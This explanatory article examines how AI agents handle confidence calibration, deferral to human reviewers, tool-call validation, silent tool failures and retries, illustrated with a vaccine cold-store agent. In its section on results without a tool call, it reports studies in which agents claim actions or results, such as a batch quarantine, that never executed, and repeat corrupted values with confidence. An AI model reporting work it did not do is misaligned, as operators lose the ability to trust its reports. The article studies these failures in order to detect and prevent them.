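Training can improve the calibration of an agent's confidence scores. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes an agent in a simulated household that was rewarded when its confidence matched the task's outcome. Its expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. The agent learned to recognise tasks it would fail, but had more trouble distinguishing good and bad attempts at the same task.

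### Acting only on the confident cases

In selective prediction, a system acts only when its confidence reaches a threshold and otherwise abstains. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to Chow's 1970 paper, which derived the best trade-off between errors and abstentions. Coverage is the share of cases the system handles, and risk is the share of those it gets wrong. Varying the threshold gives a curve of risk *r*(*c*) against coverage *c*. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) summarises this curve by the area under it, ∫₀¹ *r*(*c*) d*c*, where lower is better.

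In the table of 1,000 batches, suppose the system treats batches scored 0.02 as sound and those with the two higher scores as spoiled. At full coverage it makes 80 + 50 + 17 = 147 errors, a risk of 14.7%. If it leaves the hundred batches scored 0.50 to the pharmacist, coverage falls to 90% and risk to 97/900, or 10.8%. But risk counts all errors equally, and 80 of the remaining 97 are spoiled batches that the system releases, each at a cost of $100,000.

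The gain depends on how confidence is measured. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) asked a small model, Qwen-7B, to check its own answers. On school science questions with an error limit of 10%, coverage (the share of questions answered) was 46.3% with this self-check and 0.9% with a score based on average token probabilities. On questions designed around common misconceptions, the benefit was modest, and a different token-based score did better.

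Selective prediction also relies on accuracy rising with confidence. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) tested this on film ratings, using older data to set the abstention rule and newer data to test it. Abstaining more often did not steadily improve accuracy. The paper proposes recalculating the accuracy at each confidence level from recent cases and stopping automatic actions at levels where accuracy falls as confidence rises.

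For an agent midway through a task, abstaining has a further drawback that the curve omits. If the cold-store agent stops after the quarantine but before ordering replacements, the clinic has no vaccines.

### Deferring to a person

Learning to defer takes into account the expert's accuracy as well as the model's. Designers train the deferral rule on past cases that include both the correct answer and the expert's answer, so that it hands over a case only when the expert is likely to do better than the model.

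Suppose a pharmacist's review costs $300, and the pharmacist wrongly releases 2% of spoiled batches and wrongly discards 5% of good ones. The expected cost of deferral is

300 + 0.02 × 100,000*p* + 0.05 × 5,000(1 − *p*) = 550 + 1,750*p*.

Release is now cheapest below a spoilage probability of about 0.006, review is cheapest from there to 0.66, and discarding is cheapest above that. At 0.10, review costs $725 and discarding costs $4,500. If the pharmacist is tired and misses 20% of spoiled batches, the threshold for discarding falls from 0.66 to 0.18. A batch at 0.30 should therefore go to an alert pharmacist, but should be discarded without review if the only pharmacist available is that tired.

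In the Swedish MASAI breast-cancer screening trial of 105,915 women, one radiologist read mammograms with an AI score of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that this approach found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading, and reduced the reading workload by 44.2%. The radiologists also used the software as decision support, so the routing may not explain the whole increase in detection. At least one radiologist still read every mammogram, so the trial supports using a score to allocate human attention but does not test screening without a human reader.

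The trial used version 1.7 of the software. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, version 1.7 gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers detected by screening, and version 2.1 gave it to 93.5%. An upgrade would change which women get a second reader, even if the hospital kept the same rule.

Deferral can also waste information, because the final decision comes from either the model or the expert. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) shows that combining information from both can lead to better decisions. For example, a pharmacist may know that somebody left the bay door open, while the model has all 360 readings, and neither source alone is enough to tell whether the batch has spoiled.

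The main objection to deferral is that it assumes a competent reviewer is available. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) states that its analysis does not cover changes in experts' behaviour or limits on their availability. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) simulates both, with experts whose accuracy drifts between perfect and random, but a real system would first have to find out how accurate its current reviewer is, such as the pharmacist on duty that night.

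*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard et al., 2026) accounts for reviewer availability by including the queue in the decision. Its rule defers a case only if the expected loss from the model's error outweighs the burden of review plus the delay that one more case adds for later ones. The threshold for deferral therefore rises with the backlog, and a case that would go to the pharmacist at midnight might not at 5 a.m., when forty batches are waiting. In the paper's tests on medical exam questions, accounting for the queue made little difference when experts kept up but was essential when they fell behind.

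Their system estimates the model's reliability from the experts' answers, which it gets only for deferred cases. If a few lucky results make a confidence level look safe, the system stops deferring at that level and never receives the evidence that would correct the estimate. Saketos and colleagues counter this with a pessimistic estimate of accuracy until enough reviews have come in. They also assume that the experts are always right. In the cold store, a pharmacist who wrongly confirmed a "sound" verdict would release a spoiled batch and add a false success to the model's record.

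## Tool calls: from model text to executed command

Batch B-1047 can meet the confidence threshold for quarantine and still be available for loading if the request goes wrong between the model and the warehouse database.

### The path of a call

Before the model runs, the harness copies each server's list of tools into the prompt. The model picks a tool and writes a call:

```json
{
  "name": "quarantine_batch",
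  "arguments": {
    "batch_id": "B-1047",
    "reason": "above 8 °C for 95 minutes"
  }
}
```

The harness finds the call in the model's output and parses it, separating the function's name from its arguments. A validator then checks the arguments against the schema. Here it checks that both fields are present and contain text, and that `batch_id` is "B-" followed by four digits. If the call passes, the harness sends it to the server, which runs the code for `quarantine_batch`.

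The model never receives the tool's code. It selects tools from their descriptions alone, as Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*. The call also doesn't specify a version of the tool. According to Kim and Kang (2026), in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, the software around the model separately chooses which program will execute the call, sometimes after a wait for approval.

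### What constrained decoding can prevent

As the model writes, constrained decoding gives zero probability to any token (a word or word fragment) that would break the schema. Once the model has written `"batch_id": "B-10`, for example, it can continue only with digits. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) compares two ways to do this. One converts the schema into a state machine, which defines what may come next at each point in the text. The other compiles a grammar into a mask that blocks forbidden tokens.

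Enforcing a schema guarantees the form of a call but not its meaning. The batch number `B-1074` has the right number of digits even though no such batch exists. An order with a `quantity` of 400 is valid even if the model's figure is in doses and the supplier counts boxes of ten. A tool called `release_batch` might take the same arguments as `quarantine_batch` and have the opposite effect. If a tool runs commands, a schema that requires only text permits any command.

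Constrained decoding can hide a mistake. If a tool call requires a four-digit batch number that the prompt doesn't include, an unconstrained model might write "unknown", which the validator would reject. A constrained model has to write four digits, so it guesses, and the validator accepts the guess.

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) measured separately how often models' tool calls were well-formed and how often they were correct, using requests from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a benchmark that compares a model's calls with the expected ones. For the small model Qwen3-8B, constrained decoding raised the share of well-formed calls from 84.5% to 100%, but the share of correct calls rose only from 52.0% to 57.5%. Two other small models already wrote only well-formed calls, and constrained decoding left their accuracy unchanged at about 55%.

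Stronger models show a similar gap between following a schema and filling it with the right values. In *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026), 21 models extracted facts from documents and conversations into a given schema. GPT-5.4, which ranked first, followed the schema 99.3% of the time but got only 79.8% of the values exactly right. The scoring counted "United States" as wrong where the reference answer was "American". Some of these errors would therefore be harmless, but values such as batch numbers have to match exactly.

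Constrained decoding can also make a model's answers worse. On school maths problems, Verma compared asking for JSON in the prompt with enforcing it through constrained decoding. Enforcement cut Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 80.5% to 55.2%, but Qwen3-8B's only from 95.1% to 93.9%. Because the effect varies by model, a team should measure it on its own model before adopting constrained decoding.

### When the parser misreads a call

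Some models wrap the JSON for a tool call in tags, some write plain JSON, and others write a function call such as `quarantine_batch(batch_id="B-1047")`. Engineers at the software company Red Hat describe how a parser built for one format can fail on another without raising an error. It may miss a call or pick up only the first of several. If a model calls for a quarantine and then a replacement order, for example, the quarantine may go ahead while the order is lost.

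A parser that looks for a field named "arguments" may pass on an empty set of values if the model writes "parameters" instead. The validator would reject an empty quarantine request because `batch_id` is missing, but a search tool with only optional filters would run unfiltered. A parser can also take the wrong value from the model's reasoning, such as B-1046 when the model might have considered that batch before settling on B-1047. The article gives no failure rates, but it warns that a minor model update can change the format and break a working parser.

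Verma tested a model whose tool-call format the parser could not read. The model appeared to write correct calls only 10.5% of the time, but also to correctly make no call in 97.5% of the cases where no tool applied. Verma excluded these results as measurement errors. In a live system, a parser that misses calls could similarly make an agent look cautious.

### When the description is out of date

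A model can also write a call that was correct before the tool changed. Schema drift is a change in a tool's fields or types that its callers don't know about. If the warehouse renames `batch_id` to `lot_id`, the server rejects the old call, so the failure is visible. If the tool's behaviour changes but its schema doesn't, the call can go wrong without producing an error.

Kim and Kang reproduced a silent change with GitHub's MCP server, which lets agents manage code repositories. If a call to create a repository omits the `private` field, version 1.4 makes the repository private and version 1.3 makes it public. Suppose the model reads the description from version 1.4 and omits the field, and an administrator restores version 1.3 while the call is waiting for approval. The unchanged call then creates a public repository. Setting `private: true` in the call kept the repository private under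 both versions.

Blocking every call written for another version would prevent this but also stop harmless calls. Kim and Kang instead analyse what each waiting call would do on the version that receives it. In a test with six calls, their method completed the three that would still create private repositories and blocked the three that would create public ones.

A tool's responses can change without a change in its server's version number. *ProbeID* (2026) repeatedly sent identical requests to tools on 16 MCP servers. From day 22 onward, seven tools consistently gave different responses than at the start, although every server's recorded version had stayed the same.

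A description can also be wrong from the start. Shi and colleagues compared 19,200 tool descriptions with the code behind them and found mismatches in 9.93%, often because the code could do less than described. They used a language model for the comparison, so the figure is an estimate.

### How one wrong argument spreads

A wrong argument that passes the schema check usually produces a result that looks normal, so the agent may get little sign of the mistake. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) tested how often such a mistake makes the final answer wrong.

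The study covered 13 agents with simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tools. Because the tools were simulated, Gurram could recompute what a correct call should have returned. A validator counted a run as correct only if the agent called the right tools with the right arguments, made the right changes, and reported values that matched the recomputed results. This validator checks the whole run, unlike the schema validator, which checks a call before execution.

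In the main experiment, the harness replaced one argument in the model's first tool call before the tool ran, for example by changing London to Manchester or moving a date by 180 days. Gurram compared each altered run with a normal run of the same model on the same task, which gave 1,085 pairs across seven models. The wrong argument raised the error rate from 52.4% to 74.5% (95% confidence interval for the increase, 18.4 to 25.5 points).

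That average includes many runs in which the altered call never executed. In the 376 pairs where the altered run executed at least one call and no call failed validation, the error rate rose by 44.7 points, from 26.3% to 71.0%. This larger figure describes a selected group, because pairs were included based on what happened in the altered run.

The wrong argument turned 286 correct outcomes into incorrect ones. In 157 of these cases, the agent never repeated the call with the right value, and in 135 of those, its answer also contained values that the correct results did not support. The harness inserted the error after the agent had written the call, so the agent had no chance to catch it before execution, and the experiment doesn't measure how often models write wrong arguments themselves.

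The alteration had little measured effect on two models because they rarely ran the altered call. Gemini-2.0-Flash executed no tool in 165 of its 175 altered runs, and its error rate was about 95% with or without the alteration.

### Results without a tool call

Agents can also report a result without having run any tool. Gurram found such fabricated results in 0% to 42.5% of runs, depending on the model. These are lower bounds, because the detection rule missed about a third of the cases an AI judge flagged.

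This happened largely because the harness accepted a tool call and a final answer in the same output and gave priority to the answer. In 469 of the commercial models' altered runs, no call was executed, and in 462 of those the model had written both a call and an answer. The harness ended the run before the tool could execute, and the answer gave the model's prediction of the result. In the cold store, the operator would read "Batch B-1047 is now in quarantine" while the database still listed the batch as available.

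Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of runs with this harness and in 93.5% through its native function-calling format. Gurram suggests that a harness could prevent much of the fabrication by stopping the model's output after each call, or by rejecting any answer that follows an unexecuted call. The simulated tools probably didn't cause the fabrication. In a pilot with four OpenAI models on a different set of tasks, fabrication rates were 13.8% with simulated tools and 11.6% with real ones.

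Text matching can miss fabrication completely. The benchmark's reference answers described each task, as in "Weather analysis for Mumbai", instead of giving the correct values, so an answer could pass by repeating a word from the reference. On the same 306 runs, Gemini-2.0-Flash scored 63.4% under text matching and 5.6% under the validator. A panel of three AI judges using the same references estimated that a wrong argument raised the error rate by only 2.5 points. The validator disagreed with a majority of human annotators in 18 cases. Recomputed tool results supported the validator in 16 and were ambiguous in the other two.

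Gurram also tested a rule-based monitor that withheld an answer after two tool errors, or if the answer contained a number that no tool had returned. With GPT-4o-mini, it withheld answers on 186 of 475 tasks. In a separate run without the monitor, the model got 100 of those 186 tasks wrong, compared with about 130 expected in a random sample of the same size. Some of that difference comes from variation between runs, but the monitor did no better than chance at picking out wrong answers. Its error rule also triggered no more often on altered arguments than on normal ones, because the altered calls ran without errors.

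The study's exact rates are a poor guide to current systems because Gurram used older models, simulated tools with few fields, and one harness for the main experiments. That harness didn't give the models the tools' schemas. When Gurram added them, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on normal runs rose from 28.2% to 54.5%. Better models may write fewer wrong arguments or detect more of them, but a schema check will still accept any wrong value that fits the schema.

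### Current benchmark scores

Newer models do better on public tests of tool calling, though some of the scores are several months old. The best score listed in LLM Reference's *BFCL* is 77.5, from April 2026. LLM Reference's *Best LLMs for JSON / Tool use (2026)* reports that the benchmark's own leaderboard has not changed since then and lists no score for newer models such as Claude Fable 5.2. Agent tasks such as web search make up 40% of the BFCL score, and recognising when no tool applies makes up 10%.

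Another benchmark, MCP-Atlas, has 1,000 tasks, each requiring three to six calls to real MCP servers. In *MCP-Atlas* (2026), published in February, the best model completed 62.3% of them. Scale AI, the company that runs the benchmark, now lists a top score of 83.6%, and LLM Reference's *MCP-Atlas* includes a score of 89.2 that Meta published for its own model in October. Some of the increase may come from changes Scale AI made in April: it changed the AI judge, allowed up to 100 tool calls per task, and added retries after temporary tool errors. The retries make the comparison between models fairer but remove a kind of failure that agents encounter in real use.

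MCP-Atlas grades a model mainly on its final answer, so an agent could pass despite taking a harmful action. Checking the database instead can also miss failures. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a user asked to return two orders. The agent transferred the user to a person and never started the return, but it passed because the benchmark expected the database to stay unchanged.

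In an audit of 496 tasks from four benchmarks, including BFCL and MCP-Atlas, experts disagreed with 18.5% of the benchmarks' verdicts. The researchers also ran LiveMCPBench, another of the four, 23 times with the same set-up, and scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%. They propose their own benchmark, so they have an interest in finding faults. All four benchmarks use fixed collections of tasks or tools, so they are poorly suited to testing what happens when a tool changes after the model has read its description.

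### Checks beyond the schema

A cold store could add several checks around each call:

| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow types: `quantity_doses` must be a whole number from 1 to 1,000 | An order for 4,000 doses | An order for 40 doses instead of 400 |
| Live data: the batch must exist and be in the bay with the alarm | B-1074, or a batch in another bay | The wrong batch in the right bay |
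| Dry run: the server shows what would change without changing it | A call to `release_batch`, because B-1047 would stay "available" | An error that the reader of the preview overlooks |
| Target environment: a separate field must specify "live" or "test" | A test call that reaches the live warehouse | The wrong batch in the right warehouse |
| Signed record: the server signs the arguments and result of every call it runs | A claim of a quarantine that never ran | A wrong call that did run |

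Without the environment field, a call meant for the test warehouse looks the same as one meant for the live warehouse. The field works only if the server compares it with its own setting and rejects a mismatch. The signature must depend on a secret key that the model cannot access, because otherwise the model could forge a record.

Live data can also reduce the need for the model to copy identifiers. In *Agent-First Tool APIs* (Pan and Hou, 2026), a tool accepts a description such as "downtown branch", searches its own records, and returns a question if two branches match. Pan and Hou use this design for 85 tools in one business system. In their design, tools that change data also produce a preview first. A cold-store tool could accept "the batch in the bay with the open alarm" and look up the batch number.

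Some systems ask a second AI model to judge whether each argument in a tool call is correct. *Judges Follow the Reference* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that these judges tend to accept values that appear in their input and reject values that don't. That is a problem because agents often shorten long records to save space. When the researchers placed the source of the correct value past the end of the judge's input and left a wrong value visible, all four judges they tested did no better than chance at separating correct arguments from wrong ones, with AUROCs of 0.40 to 0.49.

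Their remedy is to have a separate model read the full record and write down what the argument should be, without seeing the proposed value. With that note in their input, the judges reached AUROCs of at least 0.98 on the same test. Hiding the proposed value matters, because when the researchers instead searched the record for it and gave the judges the matching excerpts, the judges' scores for wrong values rose too. In the cold store, a search for B-1046 would find a real batch on a nearby shelf, and a judge could take that as support for quarantining it.

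## Tool results: errors the model sees and errors it does not

After the warehouse database runs `quarantine_batch`, the harness receives one of four things: a value, an error, nothing, or an answer that arrives after the harness has stopped waiting. The harness converts the outcome to text and adds it to the model's context, which is everything the model reads before writing its next step. A successful quarantine might add this:

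```json
{"call_id": "c-17", "batch_id": "B-1047", "status": "quarantined"}
```

The model sees the database only through tool results, so it can detect a wrong result only from the result's text or by making another call.

Tool errors have no standard form. According to *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026), a failed call may carry an `is_error` field, a `"success": false` field, a non-zero exit code, or a message that begins like a Python error. A harness that checks for only one of these can treat the others as ordinary results. Position also matters. In one experiment, moving the error message out of the tool's result without adding guidance made two small models much less likely to stop calling a tool after an unrecoverable error.

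An empty result can mean that nothing matched or that the service misinterpreted the query. Ye and Dang (2026), in *SilentProbe*, sent four searches to a business-data service that filters by seniority and company size. The search for `vp` found 28,417 records, but `vice_president` found none because the service recognises only the shorter term. A search with the company size written as `51-200` instead of `51,200` returned 160,884 records, the same number as a search without that filter. The service returned a success status each time.

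A late tool result can be matched to the wrong call. Suppose the harness times out a status query for batch B-1047 after five seconds, and the model queries B-1052 instead. If the first result then arrives, the harness has to identify it by its call number and discard it. Otherwise the model may mistake B-1047's status for B-1052's.

### What agents notice

Kraishan compared explicit and silent failures on the same tasks. The six models were three pairs from the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families. Each pair had a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, and a sibling that answers more directly. Over 1,920 trials, Kraishan either left the tools alone or introduced one of four faults:

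- **Timeout:** the call returns a timeout error.
- **Missing tool:** the call returns an error saying that the tool is unavailable.
- **Schema drift:** the call returns an unknown-argument error, as if someone had renamed a parameter.
- **Silent corruption:** the call succeeds but returns a wrong value of the right type, such as a number changed by 20% to 60% or a list with one item missing.

In 226 trials the agent never triggered the fault, which left 1,694 for analysis. An AI judge read one call, its result and the agent's next message, and decided whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. The judge was not told which trials contained faults. Its labels matched a human coder's on 85.9% of the 92 trials that both labelled.

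| Condition | Treated as a problem | Same end state as a fault-free run | Extra steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 26.8% | 63.3% | 0.0 |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% | 0.5 |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% | 1.5 |
| Schema drift | 91.2% | 59.2% | 1.9 |
| Silent corruption | 58.8% | 60.4% | 0.6 |

Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error. The rate was nearly the same for all three explicit faults, although they call for different responses. Silent corruption was much harder to notice, and agents reported a problem in only 58.8% of those trials. Even that figure overstates how well they did, because they also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where the call had worked normally.

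The end states also need a baseline. Kraishan counted a trial as recovered if it left the simulated environment in the same state as a fault-free run of the same model and task. Trials with a timeout recovered 59.6% of the time, which is within ordinary variation because fault-free runs agreed with each other only 63.3% of the time. Without that baseline, a timeout would seem to ruin about 40% of tasks. Only a missing tool clearly reduced recovery.

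The similar figure for silent corruption is less reassuring than it looks, because an agent can read a false value and repeat it to the user without changing any record. In the cold store, the operator's screen could show the wrong temperature even if the database were correct.

Reasoning models noticed 9.3 percentage points fewer faults than their non-reasoning counterparts but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. Their recovery rate was 2.4 points lower, a difference that chance could easily explain. The drop in noticing was clearest for Qwen, but the comparison covered only three pairs of older models, too few to establish a general rule. The judge counted only what an agent wrote in its message, so it would have missed any problem the model noted only in its reasoning.

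Newer models have the same weakness. In *RITE*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, at 167 points in real e-commerce workflows. At each point, the model received the correct value, an explicit error or a plausible wrong value. Success rates were 72% to 83% with the correct value, 51% to 56% with the error, and 28% to 40% with the wrong value. Calling the tool again would have returned the correct value, but the models did this in only about one in ten of the cases where they received a wrong value.

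Wrong categories were especially hard for models to detect. In one example from the study, a tool labels a viewer's main interest "blockchain" because one of the local football videos he watches mentions fan tokens. The label looks odd only if the model also considers what he usually watches. When models detected a problem, they succeeded 65.5% of the time if they called the tool again and 38.7% if they did not.

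Kaynar and colleagues also found that the type of fault mattered more than the model. Faults that returned partial data led to confident fabrication in up to 38% of runs.

### When warnings help

Asking the agent to check its results did not clearly help it notice faults. Kraishan added a line to the two Claude models' prompt asking for a brief check after every call. The share of faults noticed rose by 0.6 percentage points for one model and 2.5 for the other, but neither increase was distinguishable from chance. For silent corruption, the share went from 60.6% to 59.6%.

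In an earlier study, *Tools Fail*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) gave five models arithmetic problems and the output of a broken calculator, which had changed a digit, the magnitude or the sign of the answer. A short warning that the tool could be wrong raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 46% to 81% when the model reasoned step by step. GPT-4 already scored 86% and gained only three points. In a second test, models judged the outputs of a simulated household robot's object detector and action planner, and the warning made little difference in most conditions.

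*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma et al., 2026) presents ToolMaze, a benchmark of 400 tasks with explicit or silent faults that are either temporary or permanent. A longer warning raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's success on temporary silent faults from 6.75% to 43.25%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 5.75% to 27.75%. MiniMax-M2.7 did not benefit, going from 9.5% to 9.25%. Even with the warning, every model did far worse than on tasks without faults.

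Several differences could explain why the warning failed in Kraishan's test. Sun's models judged a single answer that they could often work out themselves. Kraishan's agents had to notice a changed number partway through a longer task, sometimes perhaps with nothing to compare it to. ToolMaze's silent errors were meant to be detectable by common sense, such as a negative price or a total of ten above a list of two items. Its warning also listed properties to check and included an instruction to stop and report the failure if no available tool could complete a step. Kraishan's standard prompt already included a note that tools might behave unexpectedly, so the extra line added little.

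Even a warning about a specific result may not stop an agent from reporting it. Dip and colleagues attached a warning when a consistency check failed, and agents still reported the flagged number in 64.4% of those runs. When there was a warning, a prompt that allowed the answer "cannot be determined" reduced wrong answers from 70.1% to 18.2%, although the effect varied widely between models. The same prompt had no effect when there was no evidence that a result was suspect.

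Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026) found in *Outcome Monitors* that it also helps to list other tools the agent can use. Their software learns rules from normal runs, for example that a price is always positive or that a reply repeats the requested identifier. If a result breaks a rule, the software leaves the result in place and adds a note listing the broken rule and the available tools. On 80 difficult ToolMaze tasks, this raised the completion rate across four models from 10.9% to 28.1%. In a separate test, removing the list of tools eliminated the gain.

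A useful warning in the cold store would therefore be specific: "Only 100 of 360 readings were returned. Request the rest, or report that the batch cannot be judged."

### Training agents to recover

Agents can also give up too early. In an example from *Bench2Robust* (2026), a customer search by name and postcode returned garbled data. The agent handed the case to a person without trying the search by email address.

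*PALADIN* (Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues, 2025) trained four open models to handle tool failures better, using more than 50,000 examples in which a tool fails and the agent takes a corrective step. In use, the agent also compares each error with a collection of about 55 known failures and applies the remedy for the closest match. Gemma-3-12B's recovery rate rose from 23.75% to 89.68%, but only to 61.4% without the lookup.

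GPT-5 wrote the corrective steps, simulated the tools and graded the results, so the score partly measures how closely the agents follow GPT-5's standard for a good recovery. The lookup starts when an error is detected, so a plausible wrong value may never trigger it.

### Timeouts and retries

Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, can handle many explicit errors before the model has to interpret them. This works best with typed errors, which include a category that a program can act on. ToolMaze, for example, treats "too many requests" and "gateway timeout" as temporary, but "access forbidden" and "tool permanently removed" as permanent. The harness can retry after temporary errors and stop at once after permanent ones. Temporary errors should also specify how long to wait before retrying.

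A timeout limits how long the harness waits for an answer. If the warehouse database answers 99% of status queries within two seconds, a five-second limit will abandon few calls that would have succeeded. The whole task also needs a deadline, because a correct answer is useless after the vans have left. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) points out that a write that timed out may already have taken effect, so the retries described here are for reads.

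Retries should come at growing intervals. With a first delay of one second that doubles each time up to a maximum of 30, the wait before retry *k* is

*d<sub>k</sub>* = min(30, 2<sup>*k*−1</sup>) seconds,

which gives 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and then 30 seconds. Adding a random amount to each delay prevents a hundred agents that failed at the same moment from all returning at the same moment.

During an outage, repeated attempts fail for the same reason, so the third is as likely to fail as the first. Retrying also adds load to a service that is already failing.

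The load multiplies when several layers each retry. Suppose the model requests a batch's status up to three times, the harness makes up to three attempts at each request, and the database library inside the MCP server makes up to three attempts at each of those. One question can then produce 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 database calls. In general, *L* layers making *a* attempts each can produce *a<sup>L</sup>* calls. With a five-second timeout on each database call, 27 timeouts take 135 seconds, not counting the delays between attempts. Forty agents asking the same question could send 1,080 calls.

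The simplest fix is to let only one layer retry, which reduces the 27 calls to three. This includes limiting the model's own retries. After a timeout, Kraishan's agents called the same tool at least three times in a row in 21.4% of trials, but with identical arguments in only 1.1%. There is no comparable figure for fault-free runs, so some of these calls may have been ordinary work. Still, a harness that blocks only identical calls would miss most of the repetition.

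A retry budget caps the total number of retries. If a service allows retries to add at most 10% to its normal traffic, a database that normally receives 1,000 calls a minute would receive at most 1,100 during an outage, compared with 3,000 if callers tried each call three times.

### Circuit breakers and safe states

A circuit breaker stops calls to a service that keeps failing. The names of its three states come from electrical circuits, so "closed" means that calls can pass:

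| State | What happens to calls | When the state changes |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | They pass normally | Opens after, say, five failures in a row |
| Open | They fail immediately without reaching the service | Becomes half-open after, say, 30 seconds |
| Half-open | One test call passes | Closes if the test succeeds, opens again if it fails |

A breaker directly in front of the database would let through only five of the 27 attempts before opening. While the breaker is open, the model should receive an error that names the unavailable service and gives the time of the next test, because an agent that receives only "call failed" may keep trying.

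A circuit breaker counts only the failures it can detect. If a response has a success status but contains only 100 of the 360 temperature readings, the breaker treats it as a success and stays closed. A truncated response to the test call could also close a breaker that should have stayed open. To prevent this, the harness can count any response that fails a validity check as a failed call.

Once the retry budget is used up or the breaker is open, the system needs a fallback. Using yesterday's saved temperatures would keep the cold store running, but it would turn an explicit error into a silent failure unless the record clearly showed how old they were. A safer fallback is to hold the batch and call the pharmacist.

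The fallback must also work without the failed component. If the warehouse database is down, the agent cannot record a hold in it. The loaders could instead follow a standing rule to load only batches whose status the database has confirmed in the last ten minutes. An outage would then delay good vaccines, but that is less dangerous than delivering spoiled ones.

### Orchestration that repairs itself

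Some systems choose among these responses automatically. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (Babu and Agrawal, 2026) describes one that detects a failure, classifies its likely cause, selects a remedy and checks the outcome. It retries after a timeout, corrects the arguments after a schema error and fetches fresh data if a source is out of date. When it exhausts its budget for retries, tool changes, time and cost, it stops or passes the case to a person.

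On 100 simulated tasks with varying rates of injected faults, this system succeeded in 98.8% of runs, compared with 94.5% for simple retries and 93.8% for replanning the whole task. Its advantage over simple retries was largest when few recovery attempts were allowed. With one attempt, the system succeeded in 94.0% of runs and simple retries in 85.3%. With five, the figures were 100% and 99.2%. Choosing the right remedy mattered, since removing the step that classifies the cause reduced success on runs with faults from 99.3% to 95.7%.

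For silent errors, the system's rate of undetected wrong answers was 0% with the final check and 17.6% without it, slightly worse than the 14.6% for simple retries.

This is good evidence that the design works under its own assumptions, but weak evidence about real services, because the tools were simulated and the recovery rules covered the kinds of fault the researchers injected. When a live model used the same kind of simulated tools, the self-repairing system completed every task, but so did simple retries and full replanning. In a further test of 30 tasks, turning off the final check resulted in one fewer completed task.

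Panthi and Abdelfattah's monitor performed much worse on unfamiliar faults. It flagged 79.6% of silent faults on difficult ToolMaze tasks. When tested on faults based on real production incidents and written without reference to its rules, it detected only about 46%, and its warnings no longer improved task completion. It caught 25 of 30 faults that broke a rule about structured values, but only 6 of 27 hidden in plausible text. In the cold store, a monitor like this would probably catch a reply about the wrong batch number, but could easily miss a maintenance note that named the wrong bay.

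## Database writes that may have happened: retries and duplicates

At 04:10 the operator approves the replacement order for batch B-1047. The harness sends the supplier's system a request for 400 doses, waits ten seconds and receives no reply. It reports a timeout, and the model has to decide whether to order again. Any of three histories could lie behind the timeout:

| Time | Request lost | Reply lost | Still in progress |
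|---|---|---|---|
| 04:10:00 | Harness sends the order | Harness sends the order | Harness sends the order |
| 04:10:02 | Network drops the request | Supplier records the order, but the network drops the reply | Supplier's server puts the request in a queue |
| 04:10:10 | Harness reports a timeout | Harness reports a timeout | Harness reports a timeout |
| 04:10:20 | Supplier's list shows no order | Supplier's list shows the order | Supplier's list shows no order |
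| 04:11:30 | Nothing happens | Nothing happens | Supplier records the order |
| Right response | Order again | Do not order again | Do not order again |

When the timeout occurs, the harness has the same information in all three cases. An error message can be just as ambiguous, because a server may record an order and then crash before confirming it.

### What a read-back can miss

A read-back is a query made after a write to check whether the write took effect. If the write succeeded and only the reply was lost, a read-back at 04:10:20 would show that the write took effect. But an empty list could result from either a lost request or a late commit, which is a write that takes effect after the caller has stopped waiting.

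An empty list may also be out of date, because many services answer queries from a copy of the database that lags behind the original. This lag adds to the delay of a late commit. If the supplier's list runs two minutes behind, an order recorded at 04:11:30 appears at 04:13:30. An agent that waits two minutes after the timeout checks at 04:12:10, finds nothing and buys 400 doses too many.

In a double delivery, the caller sends a request once but the service receives it twice, for example because a message queue resent it. The harness gets an ordinary success message, which gives no sign that a check is needed.

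Programs that retry automatically cause similar duplicates when they repeat a request after a misleading error. *Safety Invariants for Agents Orchestrating Irreversible State Transitions* (2026) describes a case from May 1, 2026. An agent service had started the work that an outside program requested, but a proxy server between them returned an error. The outside program sent the identical request again eight seconds later. The engineers then added a 30-second memory of recent requests, so that an identical repeat gets the original reply. This would not catch a repeat that arrives a minute later, and it would merge two genuine, identical requests made within 30 seconds of each other.

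A call that writes several records can also fail partway through. Suppose the agent inserts quarantine records for four vaccine batches in one call, and the connection fails after two are written. Repeating the call duplicates those two records, but not repeating it leaves two spoiled batches available. The agent has to check the database for all four records and send only the missing ones. It should also compare the contents of the existing records with the request, because a record may exist but lack some fields, as *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* points out.

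### How an idempotency key works

An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once, which is true of a quarantine request but not of an order. An idempotency key is an identifier sent with a write so that the service executes it at most once, however often the caller repeats it. For the vaccine order, it works like this:

1. The harness creates a key, such as `replace-B-1047-1`, and saves it with the order's details before sending anything.
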